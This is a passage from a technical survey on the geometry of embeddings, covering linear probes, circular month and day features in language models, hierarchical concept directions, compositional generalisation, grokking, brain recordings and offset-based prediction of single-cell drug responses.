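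To fix this, they average all the output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. They add the probe's vector to this average and find the hidden state that produces the new average. They proved that, if the concept can vary independently of the rest of the prediction, this method reaches the target with the least change to everything else. In the Gemma example, probability moved directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

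### Structure that the model uses

A model can hold information that researchers can read easily but that has little influence when they edit it. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured both properties for the category that a thing belongs to, such as the country of a city. They computed one direction for each category. Their accuracy score is the share of cases in which the hidden state has its largest dot product with the direction of the right category. For the causality score, they subtracted that direction, added the direction of another category, and checked whether the model now found the new category more likely. These are the scores for plants and animals:

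| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Information is almost equally easy to read from the two Qwen3 models, but edits work far less often in the larger one. A model with a low causality score might still use the information, since it might do so in another form or the edit might have been too weak.

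Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, looked for additive structure in the hidden states of six language models. They gave the models prompts with five example pairs, such as countries and capitals, and found the 30 directions in which the hidden states varied most. Along a few of these directions, a weighted sum of the coordinates of the question word and the separator before the answer predicted the answer's coordinate almost perfectly. The prediction failed completely when they shuffled the answers.

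They then changed the hidden state of the last separator along the three best-predicted directions, or by the same amount along the three worst. For capitals, changes along the best directions altered the answers of four models in 72% to 100% of cases, and changes along the worst did so in at most 25%. For products and their makers, however, changes along the best directions altered Gemma 3's answer in only 9% of cases. A changed answer shows that a direction affects the answer, but not that the model computes the answer by adding the two coordinates. A stricter test would be to use the formula to predict the new answer.

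Zhang and McCoy ran a test of this kind on three language models. The prompt was "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". They replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from a prompt about a linguist and measured how far the prediction shifted to "linguist". They then built the replacement from the binding formula instead, changing only the filler in the subject role. The effects of the constructed and real replacements correlated above 0.999 across all layers and word positions. At least for sentences of this form, the models respond to a change in the sum of bindings just as they do to a real change of subject.

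## Relations that are not constant offsets

A constant offset can represent the relation between countries and their capitals because each country has one capital and the relation runs in one direction. Some relations lack these properties, and no embedding can represent them with a constant offset, however much text the model learns from.

### Opposites and many-to-one relations

A constant offset cannot represent opposites. The same offset would have to lead from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" to "hot", so it would have to be zero, and the two words would have the same vector. This problem arises for any relation that holds in both directions, such as "synonym of" or "married to". Function vectors, however, can represent opposites.

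A reflection can turn each of two opposites into the other, which a single offset cannot do. If "hot" is at (3, 1) and "cold" is at (−3, 1), changing the sign of the first coordinate turns each into the other. A sign change also switches gender in the attribute model, where gender is +1 or −1. An offset works for "man is to woman as king is to what?" only because the question fixes the direction, from male to female.

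Now suppose that one offset **o** led from each person to their occupation:

**Plato** + **o** = **philosopher** = **Aristotle** + **o**

Subtracting **o** gives **Plato** = **Aristotle**, so all philosophers would share one vector. Cities and their states have the same problem.

Adding the same offset to two points preserves the distance between them, but a linear map can shrink that distance. If "Plato" is at (2, 5) and "Aristotle" is at (2, 1), a linear map that sets the second coordinate to zero moves both to (2, 0). Adding a fixed vector can then move both to "philosopher".

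### Months on a circle

"Next month" fails as a constant offset for much the same reason as opposites, but it returns to the start after twelve steps instead of two. If every step added **o**, a full year would give **January** + 12**o** = **January**, so **o** would again be zero.

The months can instead lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart:

| Month | Angle | Position | Offset to the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
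| January | 0° | (1, 0) | (−0.13, 0.50) |
| April | 90° | (0, 1) | (−0.50, −0.13) |
| July | 180° | (−1, 0) | (0.13, −0.50) |
| October | 270° | (0, −1) | (0.50, 0.13) |

The offset from January to February points in the opposite direction to the offset from July to August. Adding the January-to-February offset to July gives (−1.13, 0.50), and the nearest month is June, at (−0.87, 0.50). The parallelogram rule therefore completes "January is to February as July is to" with "June" instead of "August". Averaging over more examples doesn't help, because the twelve offsets add up to zero.

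The operation that does work is a rotation by 30 degrees:

(x, y) → (0.87x − 0.50y, 0.50x + 0.87y)

It is the same for every month, so "next month" is still a regular relation.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations in language models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. The researchers grouped directions with high cosine similarity and examined what each group contributed to the hidden states. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

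On one definition, a two-dimensional feature is genuine only if it cannot be split into simpler ones. A feature for location, for example, could split into latitude and longitude if the two are independent. The coordinates of a point on the unit circle are not independent, because if one is 1, the other must be 0, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions, so having the circles is not enough to do this arithmetic reliably.

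The intervention test, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe that reads the position on the circle from the hidden state of the word "Monday".
2. Move that position to the point for another day, and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts.
3. Check whether the model now favours the answer that would be right for the new day.

In early layers, changing only the hidden state's position on the circle to match a new day had almost the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about that day. In tests of points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

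The test shows that the model can get the day named in the prompt from the circle, but not that it finds the answer by rotating. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to "February".

The evidence comes from transplanting parts of hidden states between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues moved the part that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Transplants in the other direction produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. The circle is present at the word "August", but at the end of the prompt, where the model does the calculation, it appears reliably only several layers after the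 sum does.

If the days lie on a circle, the points between them might also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

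Gupta and colleagues then moved the hidden state halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle moved it by one to two hours. When they moved an early hidden state around the circle at a steady speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The days therefore behave like seven separate points arranged in a circle, and the curve between them may not be part of the model's representation.

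### Why co-occurrence produces waves

Karkada and colleagues' theory explains why the months form a circle as well as why the circle survives deletions from the text. It assumes that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and February should then occur together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December.

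Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose that the co-occurrence value is 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The table of these values has four eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Cosine, one cycle a year | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
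| Sine, one cycle a year | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Two cycles a year | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The cosine and sine have the same eigenvalue, so the embedding stretches them equally. Plotting one against the other spaces the seasons evenly around a circle. The last eigenvector alternately raises and lowers the seasons, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

The same happens for any number of equally spaced words around a cycle. Let C(d) be the co-occurrence value for two words separated by an angle d, and let a wave have the value cos(ki) at the word with angle i. Multiplying the table by this wave gives

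Σ C(d) cos(k(i + d)) = cos(ki) · Σ C(d) cos(kd)

where the sums run over all separations around the cycle. The sine terms cancel because C(d) equals C(−d). The result is the original wave times a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and each such pair contributes a circle to the embedding.

For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence value falls roughly exponentially with distance. The amplitude of a wave in the embedding is then proportional to

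1 / √(1 + σ²k²)

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls with distance. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the two strongest directions shows a simple circle. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

Historical years do not wrap around, so their strongest waves form an open curve. One coordinate roughly separates early years from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. A linear probe can still recover the year, because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. With r dimensions, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/r. A successful probe therefore does not prove that the representations of the years lie along a line.

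### From calendars to Bach's chords

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of exchanging words that leaves their co-occurrence values unchanged, such as moving every month forward by the same number of places. The group formed by these symmetries determines which patterns can appear in the embedding, and the strength of each pattern depends on the text.

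One example treats the chords in 371 Bach chorales as words. There are 24 major and minor triads, which are three-note chords. Transposition moves every note by the same interval, and inversion turns a chord upside down, which exchanges major and minor. If neither operation changes the statistics, many entries in the co-occurrence table must be equal.

Storan and colleagues replaced each set of supposedly equal entries with its average. The simplified table had 19 separate values instead of 300 but still accounted for 82% of the variation in the original. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

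The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. In the strongest pair of dimensions, the chords follow the circle of fifths from music theory, in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. After being aligned by rotation, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98. This fit is partly guaranteed, because Storan and colleagues computed the embeddings from the table's eigenvectors. They also found the circles in ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, where the average cosine was 0.91.

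Transposing every chord rotates both circles. Like the relation between opposites, inversion cannot be a constant offset, because it is a reflection that swaps chords in pairs.

### Animals, mammals and dogs

Hierarchies combine several of these difficulties. A dog is a kind of mammal and a kind of animal, so a constant offset for "is a kind of" would have to lead from "dog" to two different points. Restricting the relation to one level at a time does not solve this, because the same offset would have to lead from both "dog" and "cat" to "mammal", which is possible only if "dog" and "cat" have the same vector.

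Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a different arrangement and tested it on 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model. They took the concepts from WordNet, a hand-built database that records which concepts are kinds of others. In their theory, a narrower concept keeps the vector of the broader one and adds a refinement at right angles to it. Here is an invented example:

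| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0) |
| mammal | (2, 1, 0) |
| bird | (2, −1, 0) |
| dog | (2, 1, 1) |

All four have a dot product of 4 with "animal", so moving from "mammal" to "bird" changes the kind of animal without making it less of an animal. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), and the step from "mammal" to "dog" is (0, 0, 1). These steps are at right angles, so they have no common component that could serve as a shared offset.

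*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that even untrained output vectors show the same right angles after a standard rescaling. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that all word vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so that they hold no information about meaning. Let each concept's vector be the average of its words' vectors. If "animal" covers n words, including every mammal, then

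**mammal**·**animal** = 1/n = **animal**·**animal**

Subtracting one side from the other shows that **mammal** − **animal** is perpendicular to **animal**, a result that comes entirely from the overlap between the two lists of words.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often. If co-occurrence depends only on this distance, swapping two matching branches leaves the statistics unchanged, much as shifting every month by the same amount does. They proved that the strongest eigenvector that separates branches divides the broadest ones, such as plants from animals, and that weaker eigenvectors make finer divisions, such as birds from fish.

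They checked this on many trees of 15 words each. The strongest directions in word2vec-style embeddings and in Gemma's output vectors matched the predicted directions much better than when they shuffled the words. Their co-occurrence model also reproduced the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues reported, so those angles need not come from a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

Sakata and colleagues used linear maps instead of offsets to study how a model represents a hierarchy in its middle layers and how it handles names of several tokens, neither of which output vectors show. For a child such as "Osaka", with hidden state **s**, the map predicts the parent's hidden state as **Ws** + **b**. The matrix **W** can discard what distinguishes Osaka from Tokyo, so both can lead to "Japan". Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for being part of Japan, which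 they used in their tests of reading and editing hidden states.

To make sure that the maps had not merely memorised places, the researchers fitted them on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They split the other subjects in the same way. The table compares these directions with simple averages of the children's hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Subject | Right parent, averages | Right parent, linear maps | Successful edits, averages | Successful edits, linear maps |
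|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 41% | 68% | 42% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% | 5% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 89% | 10% | 65% |
| Organisations | 35% | 93% | 7% | 57% |
| Plants and animals | 44% | 72% | 18% | 57% |

These figures cover only relations that the model could already identify correctly. Performance peaked when the maps used about 150 to 250 of the hidden state's several thousand dimensions. Maps fitted on one subject could often identify parents in another, but edits made with them mostly failed. Sakata and colleagues conclude that each subject has its own subspace, but that these subspaces have similar internal arrangements.

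### Two readings of the linear representation hypothesis

A circle shows that hidden states can be sums of concept directions even when a relation is not one constant offset. The hidden state for a month at angle θ is

**h** = **t** + cos θ · **u** + sin θ · **v**

where **u** and **v** are two fixed directions and **t** is everything else in the hidden state. But the offset to the next month is

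[cos(θ + 30°) − cos θ] · **u** + [sin(θ + 30°) − sin θ] · **v**

which depends on θ, so it differs from month to month.

Engels and colleagues therefore keep the idea that hidden states are sums but allow each term to have several dimensions. This version is easier to satisfy, since any set of points fits into enough dimensions. It is a substantive claim only if each feature needs few dimensions and different features combine by addition. It is also unclear how common multidimensional features are, because their search found few others that they could interpret.

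The sum does predict one kind of constant offset. Replacing "January" with "February" should change **h** by the same vector whatever **t** is, so the parallelogram rule should work for the same change of month in two different sentences. Gupta and colleagues' data support this for days of the week. They took thousands of short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day, and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the excerpt mostly shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. The step from Monday to Tuesday is therefore roughly the same vector in different sentences, although it points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday.

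## Whether the structure helps models generalise

If replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" shifts a hidden state by the same vector in every sentence, whatever a model learns about that shift in one sentence should carry over to others. Such structure might therefore help with compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Researchers studying word vectors have tested the simpler question of whether vectors that score well on analogies and similar tests also do well in other language tasks.

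### Word-vector scores and other language tasks

Intrinsic tests, such as analogies, examine the vectors directly. Extrinsic tests feed the vectors into a program for another task, such as labelling parts of speech, and measure how well the program does. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), researchers often use intrinsic tests as a stand-in for extrinsic ones.

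*Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) compared six kinds of 50-dimensional word vectors. CBOW vectors answered 52% of the analogy questions correctly, and vectors from TSCCA, a method that compresses co-occurrence information, answered 16%. But TSCCA's vectors were slightly better at predicting people's ratings of how typical a noun is as the subject or object of a verb. They also did well when people had to spot an intruder among a word and its nearest neighbours, which tests whether those neighbours belong together. Two other kinds of vectors were poor at analogies and at nearly everything else, so the tests are somewhat related. Still, the paper found no consistent ranking of the six, and different vectors did best on different extrinsic tasks.

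Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, calculated correlations for a related kind of test, which compares the cosine similarity of two words with people's ratings of how similar they are. They trained nine sets of skip-gram vectors that differed only in the width of the context window, from 1 word to 30. They then used the vectors to group words into phrases, find names and label parts of speech. The table shows how well four of the eight similarity tests predicted the ranking of the nine sets in each task:

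| Similarity test | Phrases | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |

Six of the eight tests had negative correlations with all three tasks, so choosing vectors at random would have worked better than using those tests. Chiu and colleagues suggest that wide windows place words on the same topic close together, such as "rain" and "storm", while narrow windows do this for words with the same function in a sentence. Most similarity tests count both kinds of closeness, but SimLex-999 counts only real similarity, and the three tasks depend mainly on function.

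These correlations make the differences look larger than they are, since accuracy on parts of speech ranged only from 95.3% to 96.9%. A study that varied something other than the window might also find different correlations. The tests did not include analogies, where window width also affects the results. In Linzen's experiment, vectors with the narrowest window had the lowest analogy score but the largest lead over the nearest-neighbour baselines. Someone choosing vectors by raw score could therefore make the opposite choice from someone who corrected for the baselines.

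*Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) includes analogies in its comparison of six methods trained on the same Wikipedia text. Skip-gram scored 72% on the Google test set, and FastText, which builds its vectors from pieces of words, scored 41%. However, all six methods performed about equally well on the three tasks that Chiu and colleagues used. The gaps were wider for judging whether a text is positive or negative, at least with one of the two classifiers. FastText and Dict2vec, which had the two lowest analogy scores, did worst there. This fits the idea that analogy scores predict performance on other tasks, but six methods are too few to show it.

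A better predictor may be whether the vectors contain the information a task needs. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) introduces a score that measures how well word vectors correlate with linguistic features annotated by experts. This score predicted performance on other tasks better and more consistently than word-similarity tests did. Two later studies cited in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* also found intrinsic scores that correlate with performance on downstream tasks. Vectors can contain the needed information without parallel offsets, since a program can learn to read a property from them even if the property's direction varies from word to word.

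### How a shared offset helps a linear probe

Parallel offsets should matter most when a model has to apply what it learned in one context to another. Suppose we train a linear probe to tell red from blue, using only a blue square embedded at (0, 0) and a red square embedded at (2, 0). The boundary that leaves the widest gap between them is the vertical line x = 1. The probe's score is x − 1, and a positive score means red.

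The table shows what happens when we use this probe on circles, for three possible arrangements of the embeddings:

| Arrangement | Blue circle | Red circle | Scores | Probe's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angled | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | −1, 1 | both right |
| Slanted | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | 1, 3 | "red" for both |
| Reversed | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | 1, −1 | both wrong |

In the right-angled arrangement, changing blue to red adds (2, 0) to both squares and circles, and changing a square to a circle adds (0, 3). A probe trained only on squares therefore also works on circles. In the reversed arrangement, the colour offset for circles points the other way, so the same probe gets every circle wrong. A new probe trained on circles would separate their colours perfectly, so the colour information is still there.

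The slanted arrangement is also a perfect parallelogram, so the parallelogram rule would correctly complete "blue square is to red square as blue circle is to what?" Yet the probe misclassifies the blue circle as red. The red circle still scores 2 points more than the blue one, but changing the shape from square to circle also adds 2 points, which puts both circles on the red side of the boundary. A parallel offset preserves the difference between two scores, while the classification also depends on how the other concepts move the embedding.

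### Three requirements for compositional generalisation

Uselis and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They consider a model whose embeddings are fixed and a set of linear probes, one for each concept, trained on some of the possible combinations. They set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concepts, some region of the latent space makes the probes give that combination as their answer.
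- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted selection of combinations, the probes classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** retraining the probes on a different permitted selection leaves their predicted probabilities the same for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, because probes cannot classify a combination correctly if no point in the space produces that answer. The theorem concerns k concepts with two values each, which makes 2ᵏ combinations. It covers training on either any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or a single combination plus the k others that differ from it in exactly one concept. With ten concepts, these selections contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively.

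If all three requirements hold, the embeddings must have an exact linear factorisation, with one vector for each concept value, and the offsets for different concepts must be at right angles. In the example with coloured shapes, only the right-angled arrangement meets all three.

The proof relies on a known result about gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a probe in small steps. When a straight boundary can separate two groups, gradient descent on the standard loss approaches the boundary with the widest gap. The rest of the proof takes four steps:

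1. Choose a training selection with only one red example. The widest-gap boundary lies halfway along the shortest line from this example to the blue ones, including the points between them. In suitable units, the red example has a score of exactly 1.
2. Any red combination can be the lone red example in some selection. Stability requires the same probe for all selections, so every red combination has a score of 1. By the same argument, every blue one has a score of −1, whatever its shape or size.
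3. Comparing selections centred on neighbouring combinations shows that the shortest line from a red example always ends at its own blue counterpart, the one that differs only in colour. This line is perpendicular to the boundary and spans the gap, so its length and direction are the same for every pair. The colour offset is therefore constant.
4. Changing the shape does not change the colour score, so the shape offset must be at right angles to the colour offset.

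The converse also holds for the same kinds of training selection. If the offsets are constant and at right angles, the closest red and blue examples are those that differ only in colour, because any other difference adds distance in a perpendicular direction. The 2ᵏ combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs, so any selection of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations must contain both members of at least one pair. Training therefore finds the same, correct boundary from any such selection.

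### How much depends on stability

Stability is a strong requirement. With two concepts, both kinds of training selection consist of any three of the four combinations. The next table shows the widest-gap boundary for colour when each combination is left out in turn, and whether the probe classifies the missing combination correctly. In the first case, the circles are shifted from the squares by (2, 3), as in the slanted arrangement. In the second, the shift is (0.5, 3), which makes the arrangement closer to right-angled.

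| Left out | Boundary, shift (2, 3) | Missing item | Boundary, shift (0.5, 3) | Missing item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 3x − 2y = 3 | right | 6x − y = 6 | right |
| Blue square | 3x − 2y = 3 | right | 6x − y = 6 | right |
| Blue circle | x = 1 | wrong | x = 1 | right |
| Red square | x = 3 | wrong | x = 1.5 | right |

With the larger shift, the probe fails for two of the four selections. With the smaller one, it always gives the right answer, although the boundary still moves from one selection to the next, so the smaller shift satisfies transferability but violates stability. In this example, the offsets need to be only roughly at right angles for the answers to be correct, but they must be exactly at right angles for the predictions to be identical across selections.

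Dropping the stability requirement can also remove the need for constant offsets. Uselis and colleagues constructed embeddings that linear probes classify perfectly even though sums of concept vectors explain as little as 32% of their variation. In such cases, an embedding can move within the region for its combination without changing any answer, but some embeddings may lie so close to a boundary that a small disturbance would change the answer. The researchers regard exact stability as an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work.

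The theorem's other assumptions also limit how far it applies to real models. It assumes that only the probes are retrained, whereas a real model learns its embeddings from one particular dataset. The proof also assumes that gradient descent has already reached the direction of the widest-gap boundary, which it only approaches during training. Finally, the theorem covers only linear probes. A more flexible classifier could recognise new combinations without this geometry, although it might also just memorise which embedding belongs to which combination.

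Linear probes can classify k concepts correctly in every combination only if the embeddings have at least k dimensions. This result does not depend on stability or on any particular training method. For example, two dimensions are too few for three yes/no concepts, because the concepts have eight combinations and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. The minimum stays the same however many values each concept has. In principle, an embedding with several hundred dimensions has room for hundreds of concepts.

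### A survey of image models

Uselis and colleagues also found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO match this geometry better than a randomly initialised network does, but sums of concept vectors explain only about half of the variation in the three models' embeddings. These sums use only 49 concept vectors for a set of 180,000 dSprites images.

To measure generalisation, the researchers took nearly 30 pretrained models, trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each of three datasets, and tested the probes on unseen combinations. In all three datasets, models whose embeddings were closer to sums tended to recognise unseen combinations more accurately. The random network had a low fit and low accuracy. The trend persisted for other training set sizes, but it flattened when most models were close to perfect accuracy. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the trained probes with CLIP-style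 text descriptions.

This correlation could have a common cause. A model with better training data or more capacity might represent every concept more clearly, which would make its embeddings fit sums better and its probes more accurate. The two measures are also not independent, because the fit is measured only in the part of the latent space that the probes use, so badly trained probes could lower both scores.

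The accuracy score is also fairly lenient because it averages over concepts. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of six concepts and its errors are independent, it gets all six right for 53% of the images.

A causal test would be to make one model's embeddings more additive, change nothing else, and measure whether accuracy on unseen combinations improves. Uselis and colleagues instead studied whether training produces additive embeddings. They trained small networks from scratch to classify combinations of concepts, and the networks developed constant, roughly perpendicular offsets, especially when there were many concepts. Ordinary training can therefore produce the structure, but this does not show that the structure makes a network generalise. The researchers describe earlier evidence as often mixed or limited on whether separating concepts in a model's representation helps it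 generalise.

### Parallelograms in networks that learn to add

The link is easier to follow in very small networks. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), by Liu and co-workers, studies networks that learn addition. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new questions correctly. The simplest network in the paper learns one embedding for each number. It adds the embeddings of the two numbers in a question, and a second part of the network, the decoder, turns the sum into an answer.

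Suppose that the numbers run from 0 to 3 and that the network learns 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. Both have the same answer, so the decoder's job is simplest if both sums of embeddings land on the same point. Writing **e₀** for the embedding of 0, and so on, this means

**e₀** + **e₂** = **e₁** + **e₁**

The offset from 0 to 1 then equals the offset from 1 to 2. If the network also learns 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, the same reasoning gives

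**e₁** + **e₃** = **e₂** + **e₂**

so the offset from 2 to 3 is the same as well. All four numbers now lie at equal steps along a line, and the embedding of k has the form **a** + k**b**. It follows that **e₀** + **e₃** equals **e₁** + **e₂**. A network that has learned 1 + 2 = 3 will therefore answer 0 + 3 correctly, even if that question was not in its training data.

Without 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, **e₃** could lie anywhere, so the network could give any answer to 0 + 3. In general, the training examples must provide enough equations to leave only **a** and **b** undetermined. *Towards Understanding Grokking* calculates how likely a random selection of examples is to do this. The probability rises sharply when the selection contains around 40% of all possible questions. This may explain why such networks need a minimum amount of training data to generalise.

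Here the correct answer to a new question follows from the parallelograms, so they are not merely correlated with good performance. This is partly because the network is designed to add the two embeddings before doing anything else. A network that combined its inputs in another way might generalise with a different geometry.

The useful geometry also depends on the task. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) cites research showing that networks generalise on this task by placing the numbers on a circle. As with the months, adding 1 is then a rotation, so a constant offset would be the wrong structure. The paper notes that grokking also occurs with real-world datasets, for which nobody knows the ideal geometry in advance.

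### Parallel coding in the brain

Neuroscientists apply the squares-and-circles test to brain recordings by training a linear classifier on the activity of many neurons under one condition and applying it to another. An abstract presented at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) describes such an approach to abstraction, and Bernardi and colleagues published the full study in 2020. Their starting point is that a brain area could represent colour in a general way by discarding everything else, but then it could represent only colour. In the example, both red shapes would be at one point and both blue shapes at another, so the area could no longer tell squares from circles.

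Parallel offsets avoid the dilemma because they keep the four combinations apart while still letting a colour classifier work on both shapes. The researchers found this kind of geometry in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a task whose rules repeatedly reversed. A simulated multilayer neural network developed similar representations through training.

The reversed arrangement from the example has appeared in human data. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes a classifier that used hippocampal activity to tell whether a person was on the left or right of a screen. The researchers then applied it to the positions of prey on the screen. It scored 0.73 for prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for prey the person had not chosen, where chance is 0.5. A score as far below chance as 0.32 means that the activity still distinguishes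 left from right but in the opposite direction, so reversing the classifier's answers would raise its accuracy to 0.68.

These recordings show that a classifier could use the parallel geometry to generalise. They do not show whether the rest of the brain uses the geometry in this way, just as an accurate probe does not show that a language model uses the information the probe detects.

### Predicting how a new type of cell responds

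In biology, researchers use offsets to predict the results of experiments. They can measure how active thousands of genes are in a single cell. A drug or an infection changes this activity, but testing every treatment on every type of cell would be expensive. In 2019, Lotfollahi and colleagues introduced scGen, which uses the responses of some cell types to predict how another type will respond.

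scGen is a variational autoencoder, like the face model of Larsen and colleagues, but its inputs are gene activities. As *Adaptive resampling for improved machine learning in imbalanced single-cell datasets* explains, it encodes treated and untreated cells and stores the average difference between them as a vector **δ**. To predict the response of an untreated cell with code **z**, it decodes **z** + **δ**. This is the parallelogram rule, with averages in place of single examples: untreated cells are to treated cells of one type as untreated cells are to treated cells of another. According to *MichiGAN*, Lotfollahi and colleagues used the method to predict how immune cells respond to a bacterial molecule and how gut cells respond to infections, and to transfer responses from mice to humans. However, *Enhancing scientific discoveries in molecular biology with deep generative models* points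 out that arithmetic in a latent space comes with no theoretical guarantees.

A simpler method, with no neural network, adds the average change in the other cell types directly to the gene activities of the untreated cells. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared this method with scGen on immune cells treated with interferon, a signalling protein. They left out one of seven cell types at a time and scored the predictions for the 100 genes that changed most. The simpler method had an R² of 0.81 and scGen had 0.87.

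They traced this gap to the length of the offset. The response to interferon points in a similar direction in all the cell types, but some types respond more strongly than others. A single average offset is therefore too short for strong responders and too long for weak ones. Rescaling the simple offset for each type, based on how active certain genes are before treatment, raised R² to 0.87, which matched scGen. Sun and colleagues then gave more weight to the cell types most similar to the missing one. The table compares scGen with this final method on four datasets:

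| What was left out | Treatment | scGen, R² | Adjusted offset, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune cell type | interferon | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gut cell type | *Salmonella* | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Gut cell type | parasitic worm | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Species | bacterial molecule | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The offset is useful on this task, but scGen's learned latent space seems to add little. With images, by contrast, Radford and colleagues got a blur of overlapping faces when they did the arithmetic directly on pixels. A likely reason for the difference is that each number in a gene measurement refers to the same gene in every cell, whereas a given pixel may show an eye in one photograph and hair in another.

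scGen did better than the adjusted offset on some individual species. The adjusted offset also assumes that a treatment raises or lowers existing gene activity, so Sun and colleagues expect it to fail when a treatment turns one type of cell into another.

### Predicting the effect of changing new genes

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested a different kind of generalisation. scGen predicts the effect of a familiar treatment on an unfamiliar type of cell. They tested how well seven deep learning models predict the effects of altering genes, or combinations of genes, that were not altered in the training data. Five of the models were foundation models, which learn from large general collections of cell data before researchers adapt them to a task. scGen was not among the seven.

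In the first experiment, the data came from human cancer cells in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the effects of the other pairs. The simple baseline for changing genes A and B together was

**y**(A and B) = **y**(A) + **y**(B) − **y**(neither)

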